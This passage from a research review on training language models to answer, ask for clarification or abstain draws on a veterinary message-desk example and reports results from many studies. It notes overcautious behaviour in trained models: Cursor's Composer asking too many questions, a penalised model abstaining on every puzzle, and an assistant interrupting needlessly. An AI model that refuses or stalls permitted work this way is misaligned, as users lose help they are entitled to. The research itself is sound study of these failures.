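| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
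| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated gate and made fewer errors. It scored higher in all three runs, and the 99% interval for the improvement was 0.010 to 0.026. The gain came from ranking correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, which raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. Using the same 8,000 labels only to refit the old P(True) score did not improve the results.

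The rise in coverage occurs almost entirely at the stricter threshold. At 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector made fewer errors than the calibrated gate (16% against 23%). At 0.85, the calibrated gate answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21% and got 11% of those wrong. The selector would therefore increase coverage most for a practice that wants doses to be very reliable, provided the practice has enough marked answers to train one.

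Each change to the reinforcement learning helped on average but made results worse in some runs, and every 99% interval included zero. One possible obstacle is that this method compares each sampled response with the average of the others in its group. If all eight responses are answers, a right one scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one whatever the threshold is. The model therefore gets a direct signal about how bad errors are only if at least one of the eight responses is "I don't know". Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results.

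Changing the stated threshold also had little effect. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by about two percentage points, both in a variant whose reward used the threshold and in the one whose reward ignored it. The comparison with the selector somewhat favors the selector, which trained on 2,000 questions, while reinforcement learning used 504. Despite the smaller training set, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs.

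On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than always abstaining. Its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but the probabilities were too high because the researchers had calibrated them on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, fewer than 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. A veterinary practice that calibrates its gate on questions about dogs and then starts treating horses should expect the same problem, and should have someone mark a new sample of answers.

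Some of the apparent errors on NQ-Open were grading mistakes, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches with the reference answers. One annotator reviewed 150 responses from the two tests, using labels proposed by ChatGPT, and found that 40 responses the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting these raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006. So the selector may be no worse than abstaining on NQ-Open, but there is no good evidence that it is better. The study covers only one model and short questions in English.

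### Gate, training label or text for the user

A developer can use the same signal in three ways, and each has different requirements.

When used as a gate, the signal determines at run time whether a reply is released. It has to work without a reference answer, and the practice pays to compute it for every message, so ten samples per question may be too expensive. Calibration is convenient but not essential. If testing shows that replies with a raw score above 0.99 are reliable enough, the developer can set the gate there without knowing the exact probability that a reply is correct.

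A developer who uses the confidence signal to label training data computes it only once per training question, so they can use more samples for each one. But training builds any mistakes in the labels into the model. A gate with the same fault is easier to fix, because the developer can replace it without retraining the model.

When the model states its confidence in text, the user applies her own threshold, so calibration is essential. An owner who reads "95% sure" may give the drops without checking the leaflet, but she might check it first if she read "69% sure". Developers can also use rewards to train the model to state its confidence more accurately.

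An and colleagues suggest giving users the evidence behind a prediction instead of a confidence figure. Rather than say "I am 72% confident," their home assistant would explain, for example, that the user had accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays. At the message desk, the model could write, "This is from the leaflet for the older drops." The owner can check that against the bottle, which she can't do with a percentage. But the reason has to be the real one, and a language model can easily write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

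### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

All of these signals can estimate whether an answer is right. Wagner tested whether they can also identify questions that shouldn't get a direct answer. The questions came from SelfAware, a collection that includes some questions without known answers, such as philosophical ones. Wagner sorted them into three groups and gave each question two scores, one from the token probabilities and one from a probe trained to recognise answerable questions. These are the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is roughly average.

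| Question | Token-probability score | Probe's answerability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable, and the model is right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model is wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The token probabilities separate right answers from the rest but hardly distinguish a wrong answer from a reply to an unanswerable question. The probe does the opposite. A developer who uses only the token probabilities can withhold both kinds of bad reply but can't tell them apart. The other four models showed a similar pattern.

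Across the five models, the probes identified unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Most of that performance may come from wording. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware use different vocabulary from the answerable ones, so a classifier based only on which words a question contained, without the language model, scored 0.87.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit. About a quarter of them rest on a false assumption, as in "Why do dogs see only in black and white?" The word-based classifier dropped to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. Token probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.58, so the models gave their words similar probabilities whether the assumption was true or false. When asked directly whether the assumption was sound, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

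Setting a separate threshold for each score helps. Wagner set limits of 15% for replies to unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, though the 50% limit is far too loose for a vet. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two thresholds kept 75% of the right answers within those limits, while a single threshold on answer confidence kept 31%. A trained combination of both scores kept 81%, but it can't show which of the two risks caused a reply to fail.

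*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, also found distinct but partly overlapping activation patterns for three reasons to abstain: an unclear question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. Changing the activations along any of these patterns changed how often the model abstained. Because the patterns overlap, a probe built for one reason may also respond to another.

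### Whether to ask or abstain

Even two scores don't determine how the assistant should respond. A low answerability score could go to the dose question that omits the dog's weight, a question based on a false assumption, or a question that nobody can answer. The assistant should ask the owner for more information only in the first case.

Baan and colleagues try to infer why a model is uncertain from its sampled answers. In their method, belief-augmented generation, the model writes ten answers to a question and then receives all ten in a new prompt. The prompt instructs it to answer if the ten largely agree, ask the user for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. If the model asks, it can repeat the process after the user replies.

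They tested six models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, the collection of ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. Without the method, the models asked or abstained on only 3% of questions. With the method, using the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. That figure excludes questions on which a model abstained, and most of the Qwen models' gain came from abstaining.

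With the method, Qwen3-14B was good at identifying which questions it was likely to get wrong, but much worse at identifying why. Without the method, it had correctly answered 69% of the questions it now chose to answer, 17% of those it chose to ask about, and 12% of those on which it chose to abstain. Of the questions it asked about, 61% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly and 54% of those on which it abstained.

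Models sometimes attributed their own errors to an ambiguity that wasn't in the question. If the ten answers named different actors for one role, a model might ask which film adaptation the user meant when there was only one. At the message desk, a model that has guessed several dosing intervals for a new tick tablet might ask whether the owner has the monthly or the three-monthly version, even though the company makes only one.

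The user's reply also helps only if the model has enough knowledge to use it. After a clarification, the spread of answers fell by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.7% for OLMo3-7B, a small open model.

CircleClar, the method of Tang and colleagues, adds a check for whether each reading is real:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer would be the only correct one.
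3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the answer only if it comes back as the most common one and often enough to pass a set threshold.
5. Count the answers that are left. With none, abstain. With one, give it. With two or more, ask the user.

For the dose question, the model might list 40, 60 and 100 mg. It could rewrite the question for a 12 kg dog at 5 mg per kg and get 60 mg every time. If rewrites for the other two doses also produce those doses consistently, three answers remain and the model should ask. For the tick tablet, no honest rewrite makes one interval correct and not another, so the answers should vary. The model should then discard them and abstain.

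In tests on AmbigQA questions with four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, this count was the best basis for choosing among the three responses in most settings. Putting the same rule in the prompt, without constructing the list of answers, gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask, answer or abstain. Belief-augmented generation usually did about as well as always giving the same response. This is compatible with Baan and colleagues' results because they mainly measured the accuracy of the final answers, while Tang and colleagues measured whether the response matched the number of readings the model could answer.

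The check removes many invented answers but can't remove consistent errors. If the model has learned the wrong voice actor for the 1967 snake, it will give the same wrong name every time. The method also misses readings that never appear in the first lists, and it takes many model calls. With five lists, three candidate answers and five attempts at each rewritten question, it needs 5 + 3 × (1 + 5) = 23 calls, not counting those that group answers by meaning.

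### Whether to ask the user or check the world

An assistant that can use tools can sometimes look up a missing fact instead of asking the user. Suppose a dog's owner writes, "Please reorder her tablets." In one case, the dog takes both heart and thyroid tablets, and the assistant doesn't know which the owner means. In another, the dog takes only one kind, but the assistant doesn't know whether the prescription has expired, so it can't decide between reordering and booking a check-up. In both cases the assistant has two next actions, each with a probability of 50%, so a single confidence score would be the same, even though the assistant needs to ask the owner in the first case and look up the prescription in the second.

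Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, separate the two cases with a method called PROUR. A model proposes K readings of what the user wants and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each reading. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out such probabilities are. It is zero when one action is certain. If pₖ is the set of probabilities under reading k and p̄ is their average over all readings, then

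H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)] + (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

The term in square brackets measures how much the best action depends on what the user means. The last term measures the doubt that would remain if the model knew what the user meant. With natural logarithms, the two cases look like this.

| Situation | Total | Depends on the user's meaning | Remains once the meaning is known | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
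| Two kinds of tablets | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask the owner |
| One kind, prescription may have expired | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Check the records |

If the first part is above one threshold, PROUR asks the user a question. Otherwise, it checks the world if the second part is above another threshold, and acts if neither is. The order matters because what the model should look up may depend on what the user wants. Li and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.25 and 0.20 using 240 labelled decisions, and trained a small model to write the questions.

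They tested the method on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In their analysis of 19,022 steps from these tasks, 89% of the cases concerned facts about the world and 11% concerned facts that only the user knew. An assistant that can only respond to doubt by asking the user would therefore often ask the wrong source.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
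| --- | --- | --- |
| No special method | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Asks the user only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Checks the world only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Chooses between them by prompt | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The advantage over choosing by prompt is only 2.4 percentage points, and the airline part has 50 tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The assistant, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, still failed more than 70% of the tasks. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised task completion from 37% to 48%.

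Like agreement, PROUR can miss consistent errors. If the model makes the same wrong assumption under every reading, both parts are near zero and the model acts. Doubt that remains within a reading also doesn't always mean a fact is missing. A weak model can have all the facts and still be unsure what to do, and checking the records again won't help.

### Detecting doubt without acting on it

A model can have a usable signal of doubt and still answer. Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that giving models retrieved documents widened the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. The documents made questions easier to answer, and the models asked even less often. The same could happen if a veterinary practice adds a drug handbook to its assistant. The handbook gives a dose per kilogram, so the assistant has more to answer with and may not ask for the dog's weight,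 which it still needs.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) measured a similar gap with videos. It uses 1,404 pairs of simulated physical scenes, such as a ball rolling towards a seesaw. In each pair, one scene allows a definite answer and the other doesn't, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic motion settles, or the question is about something that isn't there. A model scores well only if it answers the first and abstains on the second. The best of 16 models scored 0.29 out of 1.

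They then trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts video, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. When tested on kinds of scene they hadn't been trained on, the probes had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91 across 12 combinations of training and test scenes. They did about as well on cases where the model had confidently made up an outcome. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each combination.

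To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added the activation pattern for "unanswerable" while the model was writing. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", this raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 60%, and subtracting the pattern lowered abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 27%. With the standard prompt, which didn't mention abstaining, adding the pattern raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. In this model, then, the pattern can cause abstention, but the standard prompt largely prevents it. The prompt mattered less in Gemma 4 E4B and hardly at all in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

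Expressing doubt while reasoning didn't reliably help either. When the researchers examined the reasoning that came before made-up answers, they found doubt in 24% of it for the version of Qwen3-VL with step-by-step reasoning, the highest rate of any model they compared. That version still abstained less often than the one without step-by-step reasoning.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention on unanswerable cases rose from 30% to 83%, while its needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Gemma 4 E4B improved less, and its needless abstentions rose from 3% to 26%.

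*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a stronger form of this side effect. Adding an "Unknown" option sharply increased abstention in every model tested, and when the option was removed, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. A developer who treats every "I don't know" as a sign of missing knowledge could therefore collect many false training labels.

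Wagner found much the same with false assumptions. A model prompted to check the assumption behind every question wrongly challenged 57% of the sound assumptions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that a probe flagged, the share of challenges that were justified tripled. Similarly, when a probe flags a message to the message desk as lacking a fact, a program could add an instruction to ask for it. The model could answer the other messages as usual.

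## Training the choice with rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model by training it on scores for its own replies, whereas a program that adds an instruction whenever a probe flags a message leaves the model unchanged. If the scores reflect the value a developer has assigned to each outcome, the model can learn from its successes and failures which response scores best.

### What scoring fixes and what it leaves

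The model that learned by copying doses from staff who could see the charts averaged −2.33 points under the payoffs in the worked example. When a scorer applies those payoffs to the model's own guesses, two in three guesses lose 4 points, while asking for the weight ends up worth about 0.55. The scorer can see the chart without creating an imitation gap, because the model never copies the scorer.

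The scores also depend on how accurate this particular model is. If it gets facts wrong about a tick tablet that the nurse knows well, its answers about that tablet lose points and it learns to hold back. A more accurate model trained with the same scorer can learn to answer the same questions.

Scoring still requires the right answer, and even popular tests contain mistakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) includes a problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. Adrien earned $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and four years later his salary had risen by 40%. The problem says that their salaries "increased simultaneously" and asks for the new total. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, first wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then answered $99,076.92. The paper presents this as a model that ignored its own doubt and got the answer wrong. But the answer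 key is probably at fault, because if both salaries rose by 40%, Adrien then earned $56,000 and Lylah earned $40,000/1.3 × 1.4 = $43,076.92, which add up to exactly the model's figure.

Large penalties magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. A 95% threshold goes with a penalty of 19 for each wrong answer. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, the same score as a model that never answers. So the higher a practice sets the penalty, the more carefully it should check its answer key.

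The costs have to be right as well. Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many questions because its reward put no price on them.

### Rewards with three values

The scales described earlier for grading right answers, abstentions and wrong answers can also serve as training rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three values fixed. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, its reward is closely related to a scale of +1, 0 and −1, on which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the error-penalty scale and lets the developer choose the penalty.

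The first experiment tested whether a model would follow such a rule if the prompt simply stated it. The prompt gave 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option to abstain and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, either under these penalties or in a version without one. Across the roughly 70,000 replies, the share of wrong answers ranged from 6% to 36% depending on the model.

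The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these without a penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty for an error was 100 points. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. So some of these models did abstain more when given a penalty, at least on questions they found hard, but much less than the rule requires. All 11 models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

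Training had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, with a different penalty for each copy. They then tested each copy 16 times on 2,538 other problems. The last two columns, calculated from their results, show the average score if an error loses 4 points, as in the worked example, or 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score if an error costs 4 | Score if an error costs 10 |
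| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 1, removed nearly half of the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. The last increase, from 5 to 10, removed only 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost 19 right ones. That last increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

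The best training penalty also isn't always the real one. If an error costs 4 points, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 scores highest, slightly ahead of the copies trained with 2 and 5. A developer should therefore train with several penalties and compare the results at the real cost on fresh questions. (These results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers also used the test problems to pick the best version of each copy.)

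Training a separate model for every penalty is awkward for a practice that wants one level of caution for questions about opening hours and another for questions about drugs. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. They suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training. Terven and colleagues, whose reward training gave no clear gain over a calibrated gate, also found that the stated threshold had little effect.

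### What happens after an abstention

When a model abstains, the question can go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried their five copies in order, from the most cautious to the boldest, and took the first answer given. This chain got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right, with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the boldest copy got 91.1% right but used about ten times as many calls.

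The chain saves computation but loses much of the safety. It got 10.0% of the problems wrong, so with a penalty of 4 points per error it scores about 0.50, while the copy trained with a penalty of 1 scores 0.63 by itself. Leaving out the copy that answers most readily raises the chain's score to 0.61, which is still below 0.63.

Asking the same model again has a similar drawback. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of them and abstained on 19.5%. Asking it up to 64 times and taking the first reply that wasn't an abstention raised the share solved to 92.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong or unusable replies from 3% to 7%. If each of those replies cancels out four correct answers, the two results score almost the same. At the message desk, a chain of this kind is more useful if it ends with a nurse, who can open the chart, than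 with a model that is more willing to guess.

### Rewarding an honest hedge

The three-valued reward has no place for a hedge. RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewards the model for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

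R = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model always scores best by stating its honest confidence. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose "four weeks" has a 70% chance of being right for the ear drops. The model averages 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and about 0.43 if it states 95%. If it guesses one of three equally likely doses and claims to be 95% sure, it averages −0.27.

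Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared term alone, the model could get a perfect score every time by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

RLCR scores answers against the facts rather than a rater's judgment, so it avoids the bias against hedged replies that reward models learn from people. But RLCR alone never makes abstaining worthwhile, because even a guess with honestly stated confidence and a tiny chance of being right has an expected reward above zero. The developer has to add a confidence threshold for abstaining after training, but can use the same trained model with any threshold.

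Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model in this style on the mathematics problems and applied the threshold for each penalty. It did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did, especially at high penalties. They built both systems themselves, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. But the formula suggests a reason for the gap, because squared error penalizes overconfidence only slightly, even when the resulting mistakes matter a great deal to the vet. A model that states 99% when it is right 90% of the time loses only 0.09², or 0.008, per answer. If the practice lets through every reply above 95% and the penalty for a wrong dose is 19, each of those replies is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 on average.

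A percentage after a short answer is also easier to score than a doubtful phrase in the middle of a paragraph. An earlier paper, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), scored whole passages. The model wrote a passage that expressed its doubts in words or numbers, and a reader used it to judge how likely various answers to a related question were. The model's reward depended on how good those judgements were. During training, a language model stood in for the reader. "Results may vary" gets little reward under this method because it doesn't help the reader judge the answers. "The leaflet for the older drops says four weeks, but the new ones may differ" could get more.

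### Why some requests need a question

A model that has no way to learn the dog's weight can't be trained to give the owner a correct dose, however its answers, hedges and abstentions are rewarded. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for assistants that handle a long series of requests. They call a request ambiguous if the best guess from everything the assistant knows so far has at least a fixed chance ε of being wrong. If a share γ of T requests is ambiguous, a policy that never asks makes at least εγT errors on average.

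For example, suppose 300 of every 1,000 dosing messages leave out the weight and three doses are equally likely. Then ε is 2/3, and the policy makes at least 200 errors per 1,000 messages, no matter how long it has been in use. If the assistant can ask questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly into m groups, each question shrinks the bound on its errors by a factor of m.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous request, and it assumes that the user's preferences stay the same and that her replies are informative. It is still a useful reminder that corrections can't replace questions, since the assistant can't learn one dog's weight from a correction about another. The same paper proves that an assistant also needs corrections when preferences change without notice, because it won't ask about preferences it has already learned.

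### Practising with a simulated user

Scoring a question takes a reply from a user, and training needs many thousands of replies, so researchers usually have a second language model play the user. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user receives an ambiguous question and one of its possible meanings. The assistant sees only the question. It can answer directly, list several readings with an answer to each, or ask. The reward is

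accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt states both costs. Suppose a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* and could equally well mean either film. With invented lengths of 5 words for a single answer and 17 for both, and assuming the model knows both actors, the expected rewards are:

| Costs | Answer for one film | Answer for both | Ask which film |
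| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 30, word 1 | 45 | 83 | 65 |
| Question 30, word 5 | 25 | 15 | 45 |
| Question 60, word 5 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

Listing both is best when the user is reading on a screen and extra words are little trouble. Asking is best when long answers are a nuisance, for instance when the assistant reads them aloud to a driver. If questions are a nuisance too, the model should guess.

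In this example, a direct answer gets the full reward half the time by luck, so a model that learned from its highest-scoring conversations would learn to guess. Berant and colleagues therefore compare whole plans, such as "ask, then answer", by their average reward over all the question's possible meanings. For each question and pair of costs, they fine-tune the model on good examples of the best plan. Then they repeat the process with the improved model, using 192 simulated conversations per question.

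Berant and colleagues report that prompted models did not adjust to the stated costs, even when they reasoned step by step first. The trained model, based on the open Gemma 2 9B, did adjust, including to costs absent from its training, and its accuracy and reward both rose. Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak response to stated penalties. One likely reason for the difference is that Berant and colleagues work out the best plan for each cost before they train on it, so the training examples show clearly how the cost changes the response. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model has to learn that connection from noisy scores.

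### Credit for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) covers cases where the model can't get a reply but can still say what it would need. The training data mixes about 70% answerable questions with 30% that lack a necessary fact or contradict themselves. One example asks for the value of x² + y without ever defining y. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards are:

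| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong reason or none | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and names what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A smaller language model judges whether the reason matches a reference explanation. For the dog message, "I don't know" would earn 0.3, and "I don't know, because the dose depends on her weight" would earn 1. The second reply serves nearly the same purpose as asking for her weight, since the owner can now supply it.

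The extra credit also changes when the model should abstain. Suppose the model isn't sure whether a question is answerable, and would have a 50% chance of answering correctly if it is. If the model can't name what is missing, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the question is more than 83% likely to be unanswerable. If it can always name what is missing, that threshold falls to 60%.

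The reward has a serious gap for a practice, though. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so the model should guess even if it has almost no chance of being right. It learns to notice when facts are missing from the message, but it isn't rewarded for admitting that it doesn't know the answer. A practice would have to score wrong answers below abstentions, as Reinforced Hesitation does.

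The researchers report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions far better than its base model, and about as well as much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. They used a stricter judge in training than in testing, to make it harder for the model to earn points with vague explanations.

### Users who answer only a few questions

Owners will answer only a limited number of questions, so the assistant should ask the most useful ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to do this with a task where they could measure every missing fact. They split each detailed description of a photograph into separate details and hid between 1 and 15 of them. A language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per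 hidden detail and then had to write a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained.

Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the simulated user answered every question. When the assistant had to write its description without asking anything, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

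Learning when to stop asking was harder. When the trained assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered less. This is expected, because the number of questions was fixed during training and the reward did not depend on stopping at the right time. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who lost patience at an unpredictable point. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones (65.9% against 69.1% with a fixed number of questions).

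They then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce pictures in six rounds and could stop answering whenever they liked. These are averages per round.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

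People got closer to the target with fewer questions and in less time, but they read and wrote more words. The gain in similarity nearly doubled, although both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1. The study shows that the assistant learned what to ask, but not whether it can tell when a question is needed, because it asked one on every turn until the person stopped it.

### Simulated users who know or reveal too much

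A simulated user is usually given the answer, and a helpful language model playing that role may reveal more of it than a person would. The assistant can then earn a high reward even if it asks poor questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi's simulated users, for instance, may have given hints about answers that a real user wouldn't know.

As a precaution, Berant and colleagues instructed the simulated user not to reveal the true meaning outright and to build its final answer only from what the assistant had told it. They also discarded conversations in which the user's final answer shared too few words with the assistant's, a sign that the user had relied on its own knowledge instead. In one of their two tests, the answer was in a financial document that only the assistant could see, so the user could not supply it.

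M R and colleagues checked how well such instructions worked. Their simulated user was supposed to give one detail at a time, and only when asked. In an audit of 667 replies to the trained assistant, 31% contained two or more hidden details. The user had volunteered only 1% of the details, but in 81% of cases the assistant had asked about a topic rather than the specific detail. An assistant trained this way learns to ask broad questions. These may suit people who are looking at a picture and happy to describe it, and the people in the study did write longer replies to the trained assistant. But a dog owner in a hurry may answer only half of one.

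The opposite mistake is to assume that the user always has the information. Suppose the practice trains its model on simulated owners who all know their dog's weight, when only some real owners do. The model would learn to ask every time. If a real owner doesn't know, the assistant loses 0.2 for asking and still has to defer to a nurse. With the payoffs from the worked example, a reply with the weight is worth 0.75 before subtracting the 0.2, and deferring is worth 0.40. Asking first is therefore better than deferring at once only if at least 57% of owners can answer. The practice can count how often real owners reply with a weight and have the simulated owners do so at the same rate, saying "I don't know" the rest of the time.

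### When every attempt gets the same score

A model can still learn nothing from a good reward. Like Terven and colleagues' reward training, most of the experiments described here compare each reply's score with the average for its group. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply. For example, the model might write eight replies to the dog message, with a penalty of 4 for a wrong dose and a reward of 0.8 for a question that leads to the right dose.

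| Eight replies | Average score | Advantage of each reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All give the same wrong dose | −4 | 0 |
| All abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Seven wrong doses, one abstention | −3.5 | Wrong dose −0.5, abstention +3.5 |
| Seven wrong doses, one question | −3.4 | Wrong dose −0.6, question +4.2 |

In the first row, every reply is badly wrong and scores −4. Subtracting the group average of −4 leaves zero, so training doesn't correct the model when it is consistently wrong. A larger penalty doesn't help, because −100 minus −100 is also zero. One reply among the eight that asked a question would be enough to start the learning, but a model that asks 1% of the time produces such a reply in only about 8% of groups. A model trained to imitate nurses who never asked will hardly ever produce one.

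Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found this problem in an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B on groups of eight replies, and in about 15 of every 16 groups the model made the same choice in every reply. Training brought no clear improvement. They then made the replies more varied, doubled the group size and trained for longer. The share of uniform groups fell to about 3 in 16, but the results still levelled off at the same point. Uniform groups waste most of the training, but they can't be the only reason it failed.

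Mendi and Bent also tried to make the assistant speak up more by deducting half a point whenever it stayed silent when it should have spoken. A needless interruption scored 0 and a correct choice scored 1. Missed opportunities fell from 58% to 16%, but needless interruptions rose from 23% to 79% of the moments when the assistant should have stayed silent. The size of the penalty alone doesn't explain this, because only about 13% of the moments in the data call for speaking. Under this reward, always staying silent would average 0.81, while the trained assistant's choices would average about 0.28. This was a single run with one penalty, and the researchers regard finding a better balance as a matter of tuning.

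The opposite collapse happened on Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, where a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. At the start of training, about 90% of its attempts at hard puzzles and 25% at easy ones ran over the length limit. Each of these lost 10 points, half the penalty, while "I don't know" lost none. Once all eight replies in a group are abstentions, they get the same score, so the scores can't push the model back toward answering.

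The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly had the same outcome. After 80 training steps it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. It may have recovered because it still answered occasionally. If each reply has a 3% chance of being an answer, roughly 22% of groups of eight contain at least one, and a right answer in such a group gets a large positive advantage. At an abstention rate of 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain an answer.

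It therefore helps if the model already produces every response sometimes before the rewards begin. *Abstain-R1* first fine-tuned its model on 4,600 examples that included abstentions with reasons, and Mohamadi and colleagues told their model in the prompts that it could abstain. At the message desk, a few hundred demonstrations in which a nurse without the chart asks for the weight could do the same. The model doesn't have to copy how often she asks, because the rewards can adjust that later. During training, the developer should track how many groups have identical scores and how often the model gives each response to each kind of message. A sudden rise in abstentions on easy questions may correct itself, as it did with the penalty of 10. But if the groups no longer contain any answers, the developer has to lower the penalty or return to an earlier version of the model.

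## Testing whether the model chooses well

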